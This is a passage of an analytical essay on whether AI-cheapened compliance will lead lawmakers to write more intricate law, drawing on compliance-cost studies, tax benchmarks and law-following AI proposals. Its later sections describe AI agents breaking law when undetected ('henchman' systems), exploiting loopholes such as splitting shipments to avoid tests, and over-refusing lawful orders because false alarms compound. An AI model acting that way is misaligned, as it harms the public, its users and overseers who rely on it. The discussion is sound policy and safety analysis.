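After 1995 the customs score rose by 18 points and the fishing score by 9, a difference of 9 points. But before the software arrived, the customs score was already rising 2 points per decade faster than the fishing score. Subtracting those 2 points leaves an estimated effect of 7 points. One pair of fields would be weak evidence, since a trade agreement in 1996 could have had the same effect. The researcher would need many fields in which the software arrived at different dates.

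Much of the data already exists. RegData estimates how relevant each part of the Code is to each industry, and the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Interactive Dashboards* track words and pages for each of the Code's 50 subject titles. McLaughlin proposes a similar comparison for the 2025 reforms, to see whether investment and employment changed more in the industries most exposed to them. The data still lack a record of when firms in each field automated their compliance work, but software sales, job advertisements for compliance staff or the share of forms filed electronically could substitute for it.

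The hardest problem is that intricate law creates demand for software. If companies wrote customs programs because customs rules were already becoming too intricate to manage, the comparison would wrongly suggest that the software caused the intricacy. It would help to study cases where the timing of the switch to software had nothing to do with intricacy, for example if a government moved its agencies to electronic filing in alphabetical order or as their old computer contracts expired.

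A second check would compare customs rules that software can help firms meet, such as those on declarations, with rules that require physical work, such as those on warehouse construction. If cheap compliance made the law more intricate, the declaration rules should have gained conditions after 1995, while the construction rules should have carried on as before. If both became more intricate at the same rate, the cause was probably something else, such as a bigger budget for the regulator. The researcher would also have to include guidance and documents outside the Code, because an agency that moved detail into them would otherwise seem to have simplified its rules.

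AI makes the comparison harder because general-purpose models may reach nearly every field within a few years, leaving no late adopters to compare with. But fields will still differ in how much of their compliance cost was paperwork before AI. Privacy notices and bank reports are almost all paperwork, while most of the cost of a limit on factory emissions may be the filters. If lawmakers respond to cheaper compliance by writing more detailed rules, conditions and exceptions should multiply faster in privacy and bank reporting than in emissions limits. A researcher could measure the difference by counting them in all three areas before the tools spread and again afterward.

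## Whether AI makes compliance cheap and reliable

Ohm, Chang and others base their forecasts on AI doing compliance work cheaply. It also has to do the work correctly, because if firms must pay people to check everything it produces, they save much less, and lawmakers have less room to add detail.

### What firms spend now

Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022) estimates that an average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Little information exists on what individual firms spend, so they worked this out from descriptions of people's jobs.

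In a 2023 version of the paper, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic explain how they searched a database of 19,636 tasks that people do in American occupations. They looked for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", then read the matches and removed false ones, such as tasks involving computer "codes", which left 829 tasks. They gave each task a weight of up to 1, with lower weights for tasks that also had other purposes, and used the weights to estimate how much of each occupation's work concerns regulation. The estimate for compliance officers was 34.3 percent. They then applied these shares to staffing and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces.

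In an invented example, a firm employs one compliance officer who earns $80,000 and 20 other people who each earn $50,000 and spend 0.5 percent of their time on regulation. The method counts 34.3 percent of the officer's pay ($27,440) and 0.5 percent of everyone else's ($5,000), which together make up 3 percent of the firm's wage bill.

The 1.34 percent figure covers 2002 to 2014 and uses the narrowest definition of a regulatory task. A broader definition, which includes tax work, gives 3.33 percent. By that definition, American businesses spent $239 billion on compliance wages in 2014, compared with $353 billion on business income taxes. The percentages leave out fees to outside lawyers and accountants, spending on structures such as reinforced walls, and profits lost when regulation discourages firms from investing.

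Firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of wages on compliance. Their share is about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found that small firms are exempt from many requirements, while large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. If AI can do a specialist's work, mid-sized firms may gain the most.

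### Which costs AI can lower

Some of this spending pays people whose work is partly physical, such as the nurse practitioners and environmental technicians that Trebbi and colleagues include in their count. AI also cannot replace people whose participation the law requires, as Ohm, and O'Keefe and Frazier, point out. It cannot shorten a waiting period or settle what an ambiguous law means.

The wording of a law can determine whether AI makes it cheaper to obey. AI developers red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous flaws. O'Keefe and Frazier note that some developers already use AI to do part of this, while other forms of red-teaming rely on people to write the attacks. As AI improved, a law that required developers to search for flaws would become cheaper to obey, unless it required them to use human testers.

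The costs that remain limit the total saving. Suppose office work makes up three-quarters of a firm's compliance spending, and AI does that work for a tenth of the price. The firm's compliance spending would fall from 1.34 percent of its labour costs to 0.44 percent, a drop of about two-thirds. If office work makes up only half, spending would fall to 0.74 percent, a drop of less than half. Ohm's prediction that compliance costs will come close to zero therefore depends on AI being good at office work and on almost all compliance work being office work.

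### Tests on tax returns

Tax returns are a convenient test because every line has a right answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the facts for 51 fairly simple American returns. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 percent of the lines right but only 32 percent of the returns completely right, because a single mistake often carried through to later lines.

Some of the mistakes were tiny. Claude Opus 4 used the official rates of 10 and 12 percent to calculate the tax on an income of $26,000 and got $2,789. The IRS tells people with incomes under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table instead, which gives $2,792. Other mistakes were more serious, such as misjudging who qualified for the child tax credit.

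In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues reported in *Law And Order* how newer models did on returns for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38 percent of the returns completely right when it worked them out directly, and 66 percent when it could search the web. It did far better when it first turned the tax forms into a computer program.

To build such a program, a model reads the IRS's instructions and writes a short piece of code for each line of a form. One line, for example, caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 for most taxpayers. The cap falls by 30 percent of any income above $500,000 until it reaches $10,000, so someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. The model then runs the program on sample returns with known answers and corrects the code where the results differ. Han and colleagues tried two ways of correcting it. One revises the program based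 on its errors, and the other, their own method, finds and rewrites the lines that went wrong. They tested the finished programs on returns that the models had not used for corrections.

| Share of returns completely right | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% | Not reported |
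| Program, first attempt | 95% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Program, general correction | 100% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Program, line-by-line correction | 100% | 85% | 72.5% | 85% |

Correcting the program helped every model in the table, but the line-by-line method did no better than the general one for any of them. The test was also small. Han and colleagues give the number of returns as 51, but judging by the percentages, the direct answers were probably tested on about 50 and the programs on about 40. Even if a program got all 40 returns right, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

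The IRS had also already done much of the legal work. It writes its forms and instructions for ordinary taxpayers and updates them as a whole each year, so the models did not have to piece the rules together from statutes and amendments. A firm facing a new regulation may have no such instructions and no sample answers to check a program against.

Real taxpayers also leave out facts. *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, a computer science laboratory, withholds some facts in each of its 55 cases until the model asks a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64 percent of the cases, the highest score among nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got 92 percent of the individual fields right, the highest score on that measure. Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental costs at about five times its average rate.

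### Tests on statutes and business questions

Other tests require a model to work from the statutes themselves. The best known is SARA, a set of invented cases based on sections of the American tax code. In some cases, the model must decide whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. *DeonticBench* (2026) gives the example "Alice's total exemption for 2015 under Section 151(a) is equal to $4000." In others, the model must calculate the exact tax that someone owes.

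According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), the early language model GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors on SARA, especially when researchers gave it invented statutes. *Imprompt* (2026), which proposes a way to program language models, reports 51.4 percent accuracy on 276 SARA cases for its best method, and 59.1 percent when three models voted on each answer. Runs that produced no answer were counted as wrong, so the scores partly measure the reliability of the software around the models.

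High scores on SARA can also mislead, because it has been public since 2020 and newer models may have seen the answers in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) deals with this by changing the tax rules and the amounts in the cases, so that a memorised answer would usually be wrong.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, last updated in September 2026, is closer to the work of a company's tax department. Vals AI, a firm that evaluates models, asks them 193 research questions, mostly about corporate tax. Tax professionals wrote a list of things that each answer should get right, with an average of about 24 items, and an AI grader marks the answers against it. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

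| Model | Average score | Answers that passed every check | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6% | 49.2% | $13.18 | 29 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.1% | 45.6% | $5.14 | 17 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.1% | 39.9% | $1.80 | 51 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 71.9% | 36.8% | $0.32 | 8 minutes |

These answers are very cheap. $13.18 buys about three minutes of a lawyer's time at $260 an hour, a typical American rate in a 2017 survey. But even the best model left out or got wrong at least one item in half of its answers. Some of those items were minor, such as a supporting citation, but a company would have to read the answer carefully to know whether an error was minor. That could take a long time, because Claude Opus 5's answers averaged 2,757 words, compared with 601 for the experts' own.

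AI can save money even when a person still has to work with it. Ohm cites randomised experiments in which law students did typical legal tasks with and without AI. The tools made them faster and improved the quality of their work on most tasks. Firms that use AI this way still pay for a person's time, so the results are evidence that compliance costs will fall, but not that they will fall to nearly zero.

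### How small errors add up

A system that rarely makes mistakes on a single condition can still fail often on a law with many conditions. Suppose it applies each condition correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and the law has 500 conditions. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent.

| Success rate per condition | 50 conditions | 500 conditions | 5,000 conditions |
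|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

This is a simplification, because many conditions in a real law don't apply to a given firm, errors tend to cluster in the hardest provisions, and some errors have no consequences. But it suggests how the software's accuracy could limit how intricate law becomes. Cheap software might tempt a regulator to make the emissions register ten times as detailed. The software would then have to make a tenth as many errors per item for factories to file correct registers as often as before.

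Claude Fable 5.1, a current model, passed every check on about half of the business tax questions. By the same rough calculation, with 24 independent checks per question, that would mean passing each check about 97 percent of the time.

Checking can restore much of the lost reliability. In an invented example, a system applies the 500 conditions for $5 and gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. A second system costs another $5 and catches nine errors in ten, which raises the chance of a perfect result from 61 to 95 percent. A person paid $60 an hour who spends one minute checking each condition would cost $500, a hundred times as much as the work being checked.

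The second system is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Vals AI shows how 18 models answered a question about how New York and California credit partners for taxes their partnership has paid. Eleven failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business. If the second system caught only half of the first system's errors because it made the same mistakes, the chance of a perfect result would rise from 61 percent to only 78 percent.

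Checking costs least per person when many people share it. Once somebody has corrected a program for a tax form, every taxpayer can use it, and it will do the calculation the same way each time. Kaplow's list of hazardous substances has the same advantage. Building such programs used to be slow and expensive. The IRS's free filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million, according to Han and colleagues. If AI makes such programs cheap to build, even small groups of firms could afford a tested one for the rules that apply to them.

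This works much better for rules than for standards. A programmer can check a formula for a tax deduction against sample returns, but has no similar answer key for whether a speed was reasonable or how to weigh the labour board's ten factors. Lawmakers who want compliance to be both cheap and reliable may therefore prefer rules that software can calculate, even very long ones. They would also have a reason to avoid frequent amendments, because each one requires new sample answers and another round of corrections.

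### When the other side has AI too

Even accurate AI may not make it cheaper to get the result a client wants. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as contracts and court filings, from its outcomes, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side's lawyers do better work. If AI lets both sides write twice as many motions, each may have to do so just to keep up with the other.

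Curl and colleagues compare this with what happened to discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also greatly increased their number. Lawyers could demand too many documents, or hand over masses of irrelevant ones, to pressure the other side to settle. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase digitisation caused.

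Courts may also allow more discovery as it gets cheaper. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge might approve a much broader request once each document costs less to review, and total costs could stay high. Chang expects something similar of lawmakers, but in discovery the law already requires judges to consider cost.

Curl and colleagues describe two other bottlenecks. One is state laws that bar people without a law licence from giving legal advice. More than 70 percent of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, and New York has a tick-box form for responding. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and won a court order protecting the volunteers, but an appeals court overturned it. An AI tool that gave the same help might break the same law.

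The other bottleneck is human attention, because judges need time to decide cases and clients need time to understand what they are signing. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Courts could then take longer to decide each case, or leave more of the work to assistants.

The strongest reply is that much compliance work involves no opponent. Curl and colleagues accept that their argument about competition does not apply to work such as estate planning. A factory that files an emissions register isn't competing with anyone over it, so if the register becomes cheaper to produce, the factory gets the outcome it wants for less money. Licensing laws may also matter less for compliance. Ohm notes that law schools aim their compliance degrees at people who do not need to practise law.

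AI could also help in disputes where only one side can afford a lawyer. Someone who would otherwise lose a debt case by not responding is better off with an AI-written response, even if the debt collector also uses AI.

The reply is weaker when someone challenges a firm's actions. A union with its own AI system may dispute a company's classification of its hairstylists as contractors, and an auditor with a similar system may dispute an aggressive tax position. Cheap compliance is therefore most likely for routine filings under clear rules, and least likely where the parties have enough at stake to dispute what the law means.

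### Has compliance spending fallen yet?

The best recent figures end just before the newest models could have had much effect. Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026), in the OECD working paper *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, used a method similar to Trebbi and Zhang's. They found that compliance tasks took up 4.0 percent of American wages in 2012 and 4.2 percent in 2024. In the European countries they studied, an indicator based on employment rose from 3.7 percent in 2011 to 3.9 percent in 2023. In Australia the share of wages stayed at about 4.5 percent.

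Compliance software improved during those years, but it did not visibly reduce what firms spent on people. Governments may have added requirements as fast as software saved time, or the software may have saved little. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

Evidence from 2025 is more limited. The OECD's *Diagnostic drivers of regulatory burden and complexity* reports surveys in which business organisations in more than 80 percent of the countries covered named regulatory compliance as one of their three biggest challenges. Business groups have an interest in saying so, but their answers give no sign that firms had begun to find compliance easier. Ohm mentions reports that Meta would automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. That plan concerns one company's internal reviews and does not show how much money the company saved.

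If AI halves the time a compliance officer needs to write reports, compliance spending estimated from wages will not fall until the firm cuts staff or pay, or researchers update their descriptions of the job. When the firm does cut staff, the wage figures will overstate the saving because they leave out what the firm pays for AI.

Spending could also stay near 4.2 percent if AI saved time but lawmakers used up the savings by adding detail. The same staff would then handle far more law. Researchers could distinguish this from AI saving no time by tracking the number of conditions and exceptions in each industry's regulations alongside its compliance wages. If the conditions multiplied while wages stayed level, AI would probably have made each one cheaper to comply with, and lawmakers would have used the savings.

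## What intricate law would mean for AI systems that must obey it

Compliance software advises a firm, and people then decide whether to obey the law. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as ordering goods and paying suppliers with little supervision, could break the law without any person deciding to. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. If cheap compliance leads lawmakers to make law more intricate, these agents will have more law to obey, and its form will affect how well they can obey it.

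### Whose duty, and under which laws

A developer could instead build an agent that serves its owner and treats the law as one more business risk. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system an AI henchman. It would avoid crimes that the police were likely to detect, but commit others when doing so would benefit its owner.

The law now places duties on people and organisations, and O'Keefe and colleagues want it to place duties on AI agents too, without necessarily giving them any rights. An agent's owner could still be liable for harm the agent caused. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains that the idea builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee must obey the law whatever the employer orders. O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following design matters most in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They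 would require AI agents to pass a test before doing sensitive government work, but are unsure when private firms should face the same requirement.

They also leave open which laws an agent must follow, but give priority to core criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They accept that obeying every law could be too burdensome.

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to import glazed mugs. The agent chooses suppliers, places orders, files customs forms and lists the mugs for sale. Following only the most fundamental laws would keep it from bribing a customs officer, but most of the law it deals with every day concerns tariffs, labels and product safety. It also has to work out whose law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI, lists several possibilities, including the law of the place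 where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the people it affects live. These could all differ for a mug made in Portugal, ordered through a server in Ireland and sold in Ohio.

An AI agent that must check more rules will also raise more false alarms, because small error rates add up, as they do in compliance software. If it has an independent 0.2 percent chance of wrongly seeing a violation of each rule, it will refuse about 6 percent of lawful orders when it checks 30 rules and about 45 percent when it checks 300.

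### How much legal risk to take

An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitive to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore some things that can affect a real case, such as the chance of hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. Predictions would also be hard to make for laws that are seldom litigated, including many that bind the executive branch.

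Such a prediction is a probability, so someone has to decide how much legal risk the agent may take. Suppose the importer's agent may place any order that it estimates has at most a 4 percent chance of being illegal. If it places 50 orders a year right at that limit, and its estimates are accurate, it will break the law about twice a year. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would reduce this to about once every two years, but the agent would turn down more lawful orders. The limit matters less under a clear rule than under a standard, because a clear rule makes most orders either almost certainly legal or almost certainly illegal.

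### The same duty as a rule and as a standard

Suppose the government wants to stop lead in the glaze from getting into people's drinks. It could write either of two laws (both invented):

- **Rule:** An importer must have a laboratory test one mug from every shipment of more than 200, and may not sell the shipment if the mug releases more than a stated amount of lead.
- **Standard:** An importer must take reasonable care that its mugs are safe to drink from.

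An agent that followed these laws faithfully would often act differently under each:

| Situation | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 380 mugs from a new supplier | Tests | Tests |
| The same 380 mugs, sent as two shipments of 190 | Does not test | Tests |
| 20 mugs from a supplier that has just changed its glaze | Does not test | Probably tests |
| 500 mugs from a batch that passed last month | Tests | Probably does not test |

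The rule is easier to audit than the standard, and easier to train an agent on. A program could compare shipping records with laboratory reports in seconds and list every missing test. Under the standard, an auditor would have to find out whether the agent had honestly tried to take reasonable care or had only produced an excuse for saving money. To train the agent on the rule, a developer could generate thousands of practice shipments with known right answers. Under the standard, people or another AI system would have to judge each practice answer, and they might disagree.

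But the rule, like the age limit for pilots, misses some dangerous cases and covers some harmless ones. If lawmakers added conditions for new glazes and for batches that had already passed, the agent would need to know the glaze and batch number as well as the quantity.

### What the tests of agents measure

Developers have had little reason to train agents to order tests that nobody asked for. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) points out that evaluations of agents generally count a completed task as a success and do not systematically check whether the agent acted legally in completing it.

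*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 harmless-sounding requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally under EU law. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3 percent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. These models are now old, and every request was designed to leave room for an illegal response, so the figures don't show how often agents break the law in everyday work.

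Lichkovski and colleagues marked the answers automatically by checking the settings each model chose when it used a software tool, and they often had to limit these settings to fixed options. They acknowledge that open-ended tools would be more realistic but harder to mark. Anyone who wants to test obedience automatically has the same reason to prefer duties with yes/no answers, so agents may be trained and tested more on rules than on standards.

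Lichkovski and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU articles and told it to comply, but this made a negligible difference. *Statutory AI* (2026) reports much better results from making a model check its own work against the law. The system first sorts a request into a theme of penal law, such as fraud or violence, and selects the relevant articles. The model then uses them to criticise and revise its answer. On 1,000 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, this reduced harmful content by 52 to 59 percentage points. The reduction was about 10 points larger than with a standard method based on general principles, and the process took less than half the computing time.

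The two experiments tested different things, so they do not prove that the checking step made the difference. Selecting a few relevant articles could make a long legal code more manageable for an agent. But models' training data probably already covers fraud and violence well, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with an obscure customs provision.

### Do AI systems agree on what a standard means?

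*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. A developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices as training data. If models interpret a principle differently, the trained system's behaviour will depend on which model judged the answers.

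A study by He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's first published constitution and asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. The study calls the principles rules, but many work as standards. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that an answer must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

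Judges often narrow such disagreements by adopting a shared method of interpretation, such as following the literal words or the purpose. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions for AI models based on such methods. They found that giving all five models the same instruction usually made them agree more, though some instructions worked much better than others for a given principle.

They also had a model reword five of the principles. One judging model then applied each version using all 12 methods of interpretation in turn. A score of 0 means that every method gave the same answer, and 1 means an even split. These are three of the results, with the principles shortened:

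| Original principle | Score | Reworded principle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | 0.345 | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |

A score of 0.413 is about what would result if one in twelve dissented in every conversation. Small changes in wording removed most of the disagreement. Seven people reviewed the new versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones shown here.

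Even so, the first two may be easier to agree on partly because they require less. A soup recipe neither condones nor opposes torture, so it clearly meets only the new version. He and his colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what the rulemaker intended. A legislature could get AI agents to agree on the mug standard by changing "take reasonable care" to "do not sell mugs known to be unsafe", but the importer's agent could then comply by never finding out whether its mugs are unsafe.

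The agent will skip the test for two shipments of 190 mugs if it reads the testing rule literally, but will probably order one if it follows the rule's purpose. Participants at a 2025 workshop at the University of Cambridge raised the choice of interpretive method as an unsolved design problem, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). If legislators do not specify a method, developers will in effect choose one. The models that He and colleagues tested leaned towards broad readings by default, to a degree that varied by model and by principle.

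Agreement among agents is also risky. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change every law-following agent's behaviour at once by reinterpreting a law, which would magnify the effect of a mistaken ruling. They suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first. A vague standard would give a single judge more room to reinterpret the law than a detailed rule would.

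### When an agent obeys too much

People often ignore rules that no longer make sense. Suppose a customs rule from 1974 requires importers to post three paper copies of each invoice to an office that closed in 1998. Human importers stopped doing this long ago, and no official minds. An AI agent that had to obey every rule in full could not comply with this one, so it could not import anything.

Rules can also conflict. One law might require a lead test before customs clears a shipment, while another forbids anyone to open the boxes until customs has cleared them. A human importer would phone customs and ask what to do. An AI agent could do the same if its developer had allowed for this, but otherwise it might refuse the order or break whichever rule it gave less weight. Each new rule could conflict with those already in force, so such problems are likely to become more common as law grows.

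Officials sometimes write a rule broadly because that is simpler, and don't expect anyone to enforce it in full. Automated compliance would undermine that expectation. Lawfare describes research on European data protection law, where moving from selective enforcement to automatic monitoring could give force to rules that regulators rarely enforce now, even if legislators never meant them to apply so strictly. Many people dislike complete enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

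Kolt and colleagues warn that strict obedience can sometimes be unjust or harmful. The law excuses some violations, such as breaking a minor rule to prevent a serious injury, and some acts of civil disobedience are morally admirable. They regard the law as a minimum for safe and ethical AI, and say other methods must supply the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise doubt that an agent should avoid every action that might be illegal, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

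Law-following agents could make law more intricate even if lawmakers had no new goals. Police today might tolerate driving at 60 where the limit is 55, but a car that always obeyed the law would never exceed 55. Legislators who liked the old arrangement would have to raise the limit or write down when a driver may exceed it. Each exception they wrote down would add a condition to the law that is now left to officials' common sense.

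A standard avoids some of this. An agent with a duty to keep adequate import records would not need to post invoices to a closed office. But the agent might be too cautious in a different way, testing every mug because it could not tell how much care was enough.

### What developers write for their own models

AI companies also write instructions for AI systems, and can make them as detailed as they like. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. In the 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic accepts that rules make violations easier to identify, but generally prefers judgement because rules cannot anticipate every situation.

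Both companies still set some firm limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* quotes one that forbids giving serious help to people who want to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It compares the rest of such documents to virtue ethics, because they rely on the model's good character in situations the rules don't cover.

Companies that could have written thousands of rules chose to rely on judgement for most situations and to keep rules for a few extreme dangers, which is some evidence against writing very detailed instructions for capable AI systems. The evidence is mixed, however. Kolt and colleagues note that these documents had been getting longer and more complex, and OpenAI's cuts to its style guidance are weak evidence of how it would write a customs code.

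Like law, company documents contain both rules and standards, and OpenAI's has included a "chain of command" that ranks some instructions above others, much as a constitution ranks above a statute. But no legislature votes on these documents, and no independent court hears appeals or sets precedents about what they mean. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has much more public legitimacy, and that it offers many more worked examples because courts have applied it to real disputes.

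A company can also retrain a model whose judgement turns out badly, which a legislature cannot do to a firm. A customs agency deals with AI agents from many developers, working for owners who may want to pay as little duty as possible. It therefore has more reason to want rules that outsiders can check, even if a company would do better to rely on judgement in its own models.

### Loopholes and patches

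The importer's agent can avoid the lead test by splitting its order. If a test costs $400 and sending 380 mugs as two shipments adds $90 to the freight bill, the split saves $310 without breaking any rule. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that this limits law-following AI, since the law will always have gaps, clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and using a loophole is by definition legal.

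Lawmakers might respond by counting all shipments from one supplier within 30 days as a single shipment. The agent could then wait 31 days, or buy half the mugs from a second supplier. If lawmakers next treated suppliers with the same owner as one supplier, every importer, including those that had never tried to avoid a test, would have to track dates and find out who owned its suppliers.

Each patch may also create a new gap by interacting with existing provisions. A law with 100 provisions contains 4,950 pairs that might interact, and adding ten patches raises that to 5,995. Most of these pairs will be harmless, but an AI system can search them far faster than a human adviser and share what it finds with every client.

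Governments could use the same ability first. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek et al., 2022) proposes an AI tool that would look for tax-avoidance strategies so that the authorities could block them before taxpayers used them. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) considers undiscovered flaws in the law that could cause serious disruption as soon as someone exploited them. Its main example comes from Australia, where several members of parliament lost their seats in 2017 because of an old constitutional ban on dual citizens. Some of them had not known they held a second citizenship. Finding such flaws early would help only if legislators agreed on how to fix them.

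Lawmakers can also stop the cycle with a broad standard against avoidance. American courts have long refused tax benefits to some transactions whose only real purpose is to save tax, and Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A similar clause for mugs could count shipments as one if the importer had no substantial reason to split them except to avoid a test. This would cover both the 31-day wait and the second supplier without further patches.

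Such a clause needs a way to identify the agent's reason. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could look for a functional equivalent of intention in an AI system. A court could also ask whether the split would have made business sense without the testing rule. It would not have if all it did was add $90 to the freight bill, but an importer with a very small warehouse might have a good reason to split its orders.

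The clause leaves that importer less certain, because they can no longer rely on the number 200. It also may not keep the law simple, since American tax law has both a doctrine against avoidance and many detailed provisions that close particular loopholes. But the doctrine does give a law-following agent an instruction that the detailed rules lack, which is to stop looking for ways around them.

### Law written as code

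Some governments and researchers want to go beyond detailed rules and publish law in a form that computers can execute, known as "rules as code". The lead-testing rule would become a short program that takes the number of mugs in a shipment and returns "test" or "no test". Every agent that used the official program would get the same answer from the same facts, and an amendment would reach all of them as soon as the government updated the program.

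Writing the program can also expose mistakes in a law before it takes effect. A programmer would have to ask whether a cup and saucer sold together count as one item or two. If the program also included the ban on opening sealed boxes, testing it could show that no sequence of actions satisfies both laws. These benefits are greatest for intricate rules, such as the tax calculations that AI systems handled far better after turning them into programs.

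Legal scholars have doubted for years that law in general can be translated into code, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote several of them. In 2014, Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero described a clash between inflexible code and law that is open to interpretation, and in 2016 Mark Chinen wrote that law cannot always be reduced to a set of decision rules. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that modern AI systems can read ordinary legal language, so nobody has to translate the law into code before an agent can follow it. This weakens the objection that machines cannot obey standards, but it also removes one of the main reasons for writing law as code.

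If a programming error made the official program return "no test" when the statute's text required one, a court would have to decide whether the program or the text was the law. Agents could not fully trust the program if the text prevailed, but if the program prevailed, a programmer's mistake would have changed the law without a vote.

Kolt and colleagues discuss combining machine learning, which would interpret text, with a formal program, which would apply the rules. In the mug business, a language model would read the supplier's description and decide whether each item was a mug, and the program would then count the mugs and apply the limit of 200. Even if the program counted correctly, a dispute over whether a decorative pencil holder with a handle was a mug would still need a judge.

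## What intricate law would mean for people's knowledge of the law

An importer whose AI agent handles customs law could comply for years without learning any of it. Whether that matters depends on why people should know the law. If the only reason is to help them obey it, software that handles compliance for them is enough. But legal philosophers and courts have given other reasons.

### Fuller's king and the doctrine of fair notice

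In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex publishes a code so obscure that neither citizens nor lawyers can understand a sentence of it. In another, he demands things nobody can do. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent with one another and possible to obey. They should not apply to past conduct or change too often, and officials should enforce them as written.

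Micro-directives would meet only some of these requirements. A speed limit of 40 mph shown on a dashboard is clear, and a driver can obey it. But the limit might change every few minutes, and the law behind it would not exist in a form anyone could read.

Fuller knew that few people read statutes, but gave reasons for publishing them anyway. Many people copy the few who do read them. Publication also lets the public criticise a law and notice when officials ignore it. These benefits require only that some people understand the law, so they could continue even if the law were quite intricate, but not if only machines could follow it.

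American courts apply a narrower requirement called fair notice. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, quote two of the main Supreme Court cases. In 1931 the Court said criminal law should give warning "in language that the common world will understand", and refused to treat a stolen aeroplane as a stolen "vehicle". In 1972 it held that laws must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what they prohibit.

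In practice, courts mostly use the fair notice doctrine to strike down vague laws, such as Montana's reasonable-speed law. A rule with 500 precise conditions is not vague, so it would probably survive a fair notice challenge even if hardly anyone could apply it without help. The doctrine therefore gives lawmakers a reason to prefer rules to standards, but little reason to keep the rules short.

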